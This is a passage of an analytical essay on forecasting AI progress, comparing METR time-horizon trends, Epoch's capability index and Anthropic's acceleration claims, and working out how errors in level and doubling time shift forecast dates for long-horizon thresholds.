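A high ratio doesn't by itself lead Anthropic to conclude that AI is speeding up AI research. The system card asks whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's progress, and gives four reasons for thinking that it had not:

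1. In interviews, the people behind the gains that Anthropic could identify said they had made them without significant help from AI.
2. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models, so it can't show how much Mythos Preview itself will speed up research.
3. Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power, so Anthropic estimates that overall progress sped up by less than a factor of two.
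4. Early reports of major research contributions by the model turned out to be exaggerated when Anthropic followed them up.

The first reason is the most direct, but the public can't check it because Anthropic gave further details only to external reviewers. All four reasons are about what caused the speed-up, not whether it happened.

People outside Anthropic disagreed about whether progress had sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Anthropic's index showed about six months of progress in two months, while an outside estimate of the model's ECI score, about 161, was on trend. He asked which version of the index to trust, and guessed that Anthropic's gave more weight to coding and to tasks in which a model acts on its own.

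A commenter replied that both charts used the same data. Epoch had not published a score for Mythos Preview, so Ramez Naam, who made the second chart, had converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale to compare the model with those from OpenAI and Google. Todd accepted the point and said he would clarify it. Comparing the two charts therefore couldn't show whether separate metrics agreed. Todd adds in his essay that the estimate of 161 was probably slightly too high because Anthropic had anchored its scale incorrectly.

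The charts can differ because they compare the model with different trends. In Epoch AI's data, the best model in November 2025 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 154.0, while Anthropic's best was Claude Opus 4.5, at 149.9. Extending the industry's frontier from Gemini 3 Pro at 15.5 points a year gives about 160 in April 2026, so a score of 161 is close to the trend. But Anthropic's own rise from 149.9 to 161 in four and a half months equals about 30 points a year, nearly twice the industry's rate. A company that catches up with its rivals speeds up on its own chart without changing the industry's trend. Todd mentions this possibility, along with an unusually large increase in training computing power.

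An acceleration claim based on the AECI needs to be clear about whether it concerns Anthropic or the whole industry. METR's review of Anthropic's internal data found growth 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but that growth is in Anthropic's own index, so it can't show that the industry sped up.

Epoch AI reports that on its cybersecurity index, which uses a different set of scores, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. The trend includes models from several developers, so Anthropic catching up with its rivals can't explain these leads. But two models above the trend line can't show whether its slope has changed. If the next models stay about 7 months ahead, Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, but if the lead keeps growing, the growth rate has risen.

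## Deciding how close the agreement must be for a forecast

Whether Mythos Preview was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend hardly affects a forecast for the next few months, but it could move a forecast for the 2030s by years. The further ahead the forecast, the more closely two metrics must agree on the growth rate for extending either one to give about the same result. If the trend is a steady exponential, a forecaster can work out how close the agreement must be with simple arithmetic.

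### From a doubling time to a date

Suppose the time horizon is $h$ today and doubles every $D$ days. It reaches a target $H$ after

$$T = D \times n, \qquad n = \log_2\frac{H}{h},$$

where $n$ is the number of doublings left.

This example starts from a 50% horizon of 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and uses two targets. The first is one work-month, or 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings away. The second is 125 work-years, or 250,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year, which is about 14.4 doublings away and is sometimes used as the threshold at which AI can automate coding. The doubling times below are the ones METR published with TH1.1 for models since 2024, since 2023 and since 2019.

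| Doubling time | Time to one work-month | Time to 125 work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months | 3.5 years |
| 131 days | 16 months | 5.1 years |
| 196 days | 24 months | 7.7 years |

The fastest and slowest doubling times give dates 13 months apart for the first target and more than four years apart for the second. All three doubling times describe the same metric, so the choice of starting year alone can produce this spread.

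### When the current level is wrong

If the true horizon is $k$ times shorter than the measured one, the forecaster has missed $\log_2 k$ doublings. The delay is

$$D\log_2\frac{H}{h/k} - D\log_2\frac{H}{h} = D\log_2 k.$$

An estimated horizon that is twice the true value makes every forecast date one doubling time too early, whether the target is a horizon of a month or a century. At a doubling time of 131 days, even a tenfold error shifts the date by only about 14 months.

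At that pace, a forecast date is accurate to within six months only if the level is correct to within a factor of 2.6. Recent measurements often miss this standard. Lee gives METR's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5 to 66 hours. Compared with a forecast that starts from 12 hours, each date comes 165 days later if the true value is 5 hours and 322 days earlier if it is 66 hours. The WeirdML horizon for the same model is about three times METR's, which shifts the dates by about seven months.

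A stricter success rate delays the forecast in the same way. For the hypothetical model with a steepness of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon, so it reaches any target about 10 months later at a doubling time of 131 days. The general formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a 99% horizon 7.7 doublings below the 50% horizon for the same model, which is a delay of 2.7 years. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

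This assumes that the curve stays equally steep, but some data from real work suggest that it may not. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon barely grows, from 13 minutes to 16.

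Two points per curve make this very rough, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the four figures. Still, it could reconcile Naam's finding of slow growth at 80% success with the much faster trend on METR's chart. If the curve is getting shallower, a forecast for reliable work needs its own growth rate rather than the one for 50% success.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that, at 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from capability scores are 33 times as long as those for real research tasks at OpenAI. That gap is about five doublings. If both horizons double every 131 days, the real-work horizon is 1.8 years behind. If it grows more slowly, as Naam argues, the delay increases with every further doubling.

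### When the doubling time is wrong

An error in the doubling time counts once for every doubling left. If two metrics start from the same level but have doubling times $D_1$ and $D_2$, their dates differ by

$$n\,|D_1 - D_2|.$$

Two metrics will give dates for one work-month less than six months (about 183 days) apart if their doubling times differ by less than 48 days, because one work-month is 3.8 doublings away (183 ÷ 3.8 ≈ 48). For 125 work-years, which is 14.35 doublings away, the doubling times must be within 13 days of each other, or only 10% of a typical doubling time of 131 days.

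Slopes are usually better than doubling times for comparing growth rates. But the time until a forecast date is proportional to the doubling time, so here the margin is easier to state in days.

The uncertainty in a single metric can exceed both margins. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. The ends of that interval differ by 54 days, which moves the forecast date for the first target by almost seven months and the date for the second by more than two years. These gaps don't include disagreement with another metric or error in the current level.

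METR's old and new task suites narrowly fail to show close enough agreement for even the first, nearer target. On the seven models they share, the doubling times are 174 and 138 days. This gap of 36 days moves the forecast date for the first target by four and a half months, which is acceptable, but it moves the date for the second by an unacceptable 17 months. With TH1 held at its estimate, however, the upper end of the 90% interval found earlier for the difference corresponds to a gap of 51 days, which exceeds the margin for the first target.

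For the ECI, the conversion rate is the bigger obstacle. At exactly 5 points per doubling, Epoch's interval for the growth rate corresponds to doubling times of about 101 to 140 days, which is narrow enough for the first target. Using the conversion rates estimated from models released close together widens this range to 62 to 166 days. The forecast dates at the two ends of the wider range are 13 months apart for one work-month and four years apart for 125 work-years.

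Errors in level and growth rate can also reinforce each other. Suppose a forecaster fits a line to ten evenly spaced models over two years, then starts the forecast from the newest model's measured horizon. If that horizon is measured as 24 hours when it should be 12, the starting point is one doubling too high. The error also makes the line steeper, which shortens the doubling time from 131 days to about 120. Together these errors bring the first target forward by five months and the second by nine. Starting from the fitted line's value instead of the newest measurement reduces the problem, because the line averages over all ten models.

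### Four curves through the same results

These calculations assume that the horizon keeps growing exponentially. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, tested how much the forecast depends on that assumption.

The reanalysis combines METR's two steps, estimating horizons and fitting a trend, in a single item response model. A task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Difficulty also includes a random term, because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. The AI models' ability follows one of four curves over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law, or an S-curve that levels off. Because ability is on a logarithmic scale, the straight line means that the horizon in minutes grows exponentially.

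All four curves fitted the TH1.1 results about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about 6 points. But predicting one of the results already observed is much easier than predicting the result of a model from two years later. For the three curves that keep rising, the table gives the mean date at 50% success and its 95% credible interval (the range that contains the date with 95% probability, if the statistical model is right).

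| Curve for ability | One work-month | 125 work-years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The straight line and the quadratic give mean dates that are 10 months apart for the first target and 31 months apart for the second. The second target is 10.6 doublings beyond the first, which takes almost four years on the straight line, where the doubling time is 4.3 months, and about two years on the quadratic. The S-curve almost never reaches either target.

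The reanalysis also included a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Fitting it to the data barely changed the date the author had assumed, so the data contained almost no information about when, or whether, that would happen.

METR defends its exponential by pointing to the longer record of models released from 2019 to March 2025, which an exponential fitted much better than a straight line in minutes or a hyperbola. METR also says a curve that levels off is a poor choice while there is no sign of slowing, since small changes in the early data can produce very different ceilings. These are good reasons to prefer an exponential to those three curves, but they don't rule out a quadratic that bends only slightly.

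Commenters on the reanalysis also objected that the post used only the newer suite. One expected that some of its curves would fit the data back to GPT-2 badly, leaving the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law as the best. The author refitted the curves to all the data and found even smaller differences between their scores, at most about 3 points, although the older models added a visible bend that no smooth curve fit well. The author still prefers the recent data for forecasting. That is reasonable if the bend reflects a lasting change, but using only recent data leaves fewer years for telling the curves apart.

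The disagreement was larger at 80% success. The reanalysis distinguishes a *typical* horizon, for a task of average difficulty for its length, from a *marginal* horizon, for a task drawn at random. The marginal horizon is shorter because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical 80% horizon was 21.1 minutes and the marginal one was 0.8 minutes. The reanalysis concluded that METR's 80% figures were roughly ten times too high.

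Two commenters replied that METR's curves are already closer to the marginal definition, because METR fits them to all tasks of a given length, both easy and hard. The author withdrew the claim that METR computes the typical horizon, but still doubted that its method gives the marginal horizon.

Another commenter, a statistician who works with METR, questioned the low marginal values because many task lengths are expert estimates, and the reanalysis treats errors in these estimates as real differences in difficulty. The reanalysis takes all the times as exact, and its author warns that this makes the credible intervals too narrow. The statistician's own Bayesian model handles tasks with estimated lengths separately, and its 80% horizons for the best recent models are about twice METR's. Better data on human times would help to settle the question, because in TH1.1 METR had measured them for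 only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

On the straight line, using the marginal definition instead of the typical one delays the forecast dates by $D\log_2 k$, or 20 months. One work-month at 80% success moves from February 2029 to October 2030, and 125 work-years moves from December 2032 to August 2034. The post's summary gives a maximum change of about a year, which holds only for its accelerating curves. So even a 26-fold disagreement about the level changes the date for the 125-work-year target less than the choice between a straight line and a quadratic does.

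### Why agreement on past growth may not be enough

Two metrics can have the same average past growth rate but imply very different forecast dates. Suppose one metric has grown by a steady 2.8 doublings a year for three years, a doubling time of 131 days. The other has the same fitted slope, but each year its growth rate rises by 0.4 doublings a year. During those three years they are never more than 0.3 doublings apart, which is less than the scatter of half a doubling assumed in earlier examples. If both patterns continue for another three years, the metrics end up 3.9 doublings apart, a factor of 15.

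From a 12-hour starting point, the accelerating metric reaches one work-month less than five months earlier than the steady one does, but it reaches 125 work-years 20 months earlier. An analyst who compared only their past slopes would find perfect agreement, and with the usual noise would probably not detect the curvature either. Epoch's comparison of eight curves had the same difficulty, since several accelerating curves predicted well on each of three metrics.

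The growth rate can also change after the data end. Suppose the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicts, from 10-fold growth a year to about 3.3-fold, comes after exactly one year. It would delay reaching a horizon of one work-month by less than two months, because the horizon would nearly be that long when growth slowed. It would delay reaching a horizon of 125 work-years by three years.

Other evidence points towards faster growth. After its November 2026 review of Anthropic, METR considered a speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times plausible for that company, according to Infobae. If the growth of time horizons in general sped up by the same factors from a doubling time of 131 days, a time horizon of 125 work-years would be 1.7 to 4.0 years away instead of 5.1.

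Outsiders can do little to narrow that range. According to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of rapid self-improvement who thought too much was missing from the report, and notes that METR's Ajeya Cotra also wanted far more concrete evidence.

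Several well-known forecasters nevertheless moved their dates forward after the report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi welcomes the direction of these updates but asks whether people should be so sensitive to the exact points on Anthropic's graph. The arithmetic supports that worry, because a few new points at the end of a series can move the forecast date for a distant threshold by more than a year.

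Agreement between two metrics helps least with these problems. If both metrics follow the same models, a change in how developers train those models will alter both trends at once, and forecasters could not have predicted the change from the earlier agreement.

### Testing a trend on later models

A better reason to trust a trend is its predictive validity, and testing that on later models needs some decisions in advance:

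1. Freeze the trend. Record the fitted line, the version of the metric and the success rate on a given date, and don't refit afterwards.
2. Say which later models count, such as every new record or all main releases from certain developers.
3. Choose a simple baseline. One is no change, which predicts that later models will only match the current record. Another is an older, slower trend.
4. Measure the misses in doublings, so that predicting half the true value counts the same as predicting twice the true value.

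The baseline matters because almost any rising line looks accurate when the metric is rising. A complicated model of AI progress adds something only if it predicts better than a simple straight line.

METR's first published trend is old enough to test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025 version) reported a doubling time of about seven months. A simple test starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's TH1 horizon of 56 minutes and extends it at that rate to four later models. METR also measured all four on TH1, so the change of suite doesn't affect the comparison.

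| Model | Frozen trend (minutes) | No change (minutes) | Measured on TH1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 66 | 56 | 94 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 74 | 56 | 86 |
| GPT-5 | 96 | 56 | 138 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 136 | 56 | 289 |

The frozen trend missed by 0.58 doublings on average and the no-change baseline by 1.26, so the trend had predictive value. But all four of its predictions were too low. Each was within METR's interval for that model, and METR described growth during 2025 as consistent with the historical trend. Four misses in the same direction still suggest that the line was too shallow, though the misses are not independent because all the models attempted the same tasks.

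A four-month doubling time would have missed by only 0.15 doublings on average, but it would be unfair to count that as a successful forecast now that the results are known. However, Kwa and colleagues mentioned in March 2025 that the trend might have accelerated in 2024, so a forecaster could have fixed a fast and a slow trend line on the same day and compared both with later results.

Newer models make the shortfall much clearer. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's TH1.1 horizon of one hour, the seven-month trend gives 3.3 hours for February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a very wide interval whose lower end was 5 hours. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that METR's November 2026 update found that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The same trend would not have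 reached 40 hours until spring 2028.

Kwa and colleagues also forecast that models will reach a horizon of one work-month between late 2028 and early 2031. If the horizon really is about 40 hours, it needs only two more doublings, which even at the original pace of one every seven months would happen by early 2028, before the forecast range begins. Some of this apparent lead may come from the change of suite. At the original pace, the date would fall within the range only if the 40-hour figure were more than twice the true value.

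### Forecasts by people

People's forecasts can be scored in the same way. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to forecast the longest 80% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The record at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among AI experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and 3 among the public.

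These medians imply doubling times between 209 and 255 days, so the panel expected growth at or below METR's slowest published pace, although METR had reported a much faster recent trend in January. Mechanical extrapolation from 1.5 hours gives an end-of-year value of 3.7 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, 5.8 hours with 131 days, and 10.9 hours with 89 days.

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median and nearly reached the other two medians. Naam's copy of METR's chart shows the same model at about 4 hours, which would exceed all three.

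The report of a work-week horizon for GPT-6 Astra came without a published 80% figure, but earlier models allow a rough estimate. In METR's first paper, 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.5, with 27 minutes at 80% and 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These ratios suggest an 80% horizon of roughly 4 to 8 hours for a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. On that estimate, all three medians were too low, and the extrapolation at 131 days would probably have done better. However, the year isn't over, and the outcome could depend on which suite the organisers use.

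Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes also shows how much a baseline depends on its starting point. The Decoder noted that this was about the same as for older models, so 80% horizons seemed to have stalled at the end of 2025. Extrapolating from that figure with a doubling time of 131 days would have given 3.8 hours for the end of 2026, while extrapolating from April gives 5.8 hours. A line from Opus 4.5 straight to Mythos Preview would have given a doubling time of about seven weeks, which mostly reflects two noisy measurements and a change of task suite.

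The same survey asked when a model would reach 8 hours at 80% success. The median dates were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Even the superforecasters' date would require growth to slow to one doubling a year or less, whereas their 2026 forecast implied one every seven months. Some respondents may have expected a slowdown, and others may not have checked whether their two answers were consistent.

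Trend forecasts of other AI metrics have also been too low. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how hard a task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. An earlier study, using data up to April 2026, forecast that this horizon might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Only months later, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was estimated at around 15 to 40 minutes, although the model was close to the top of the task suite and the plausible range was 8 minutes to an hour.

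Forecasts of AI progress can be too fast as well as too slow. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a set of predictions for 2025. Scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, rose faster than the forecasters' combined estimate, but some participants overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench. A trend's success on one metric is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both involve programming.

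### Targets beyond the range of the test

A forecast can only be scored if someone can measure the outcome. On the day METR added Mythos Preview, it marked TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described that suite as nearly saturated.

The 12-hour starting point used above is less than half a doubling below that limit. One work-month is ten times the limit, and 125 work-years is more than 15,000 times the limit. Almost all of both forecasts is therefore beyond what METR could have confirmed or refuted with TH1.1. The longer tasks in the November update raise the limit, but no one can time people on tasks that take 125 years, so any horizon of that length must be extrapolated.

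Models may also reach a target on the test without the expected consequence following. The November update included some tasks that rely on judgement. Newsroom America reports that in one of them, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. If research depends on that kind of judgement, models could pass one work-month on checkable tasks well before they can do a researcher's job for a month.

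A forecast therefore needs much more support than a ranking does, and claims about the pace of progress fall in between.

| Claim | What two metrics need to agree on | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A is better than model B. | The order of A and B, by more than the measurement error | The same versions and settings of both models on both metrics |
| Progress ran at a certain pace. | The growth rate over the same models and dates, within a margin chosen beforehand | A scale on which equal steps mean equal progress, and a conversion rate from separate data if the units differ |
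| Progress sped up. | The direction, rough date and size of the change in growth rate | Enough models before and after the change, and evidence that the tests did not change at the same time |
| A threshold will fall by a certain date. | The current level, to within a factor that costs less time than the forecast can tolerate, and the doubling time, to within the tolerance divided by the doublings left | Success in predicting later models better than a simple baseline, a reason to expect the curve to keep its shape, and tasks long enough to show when a model reaches the threshold |
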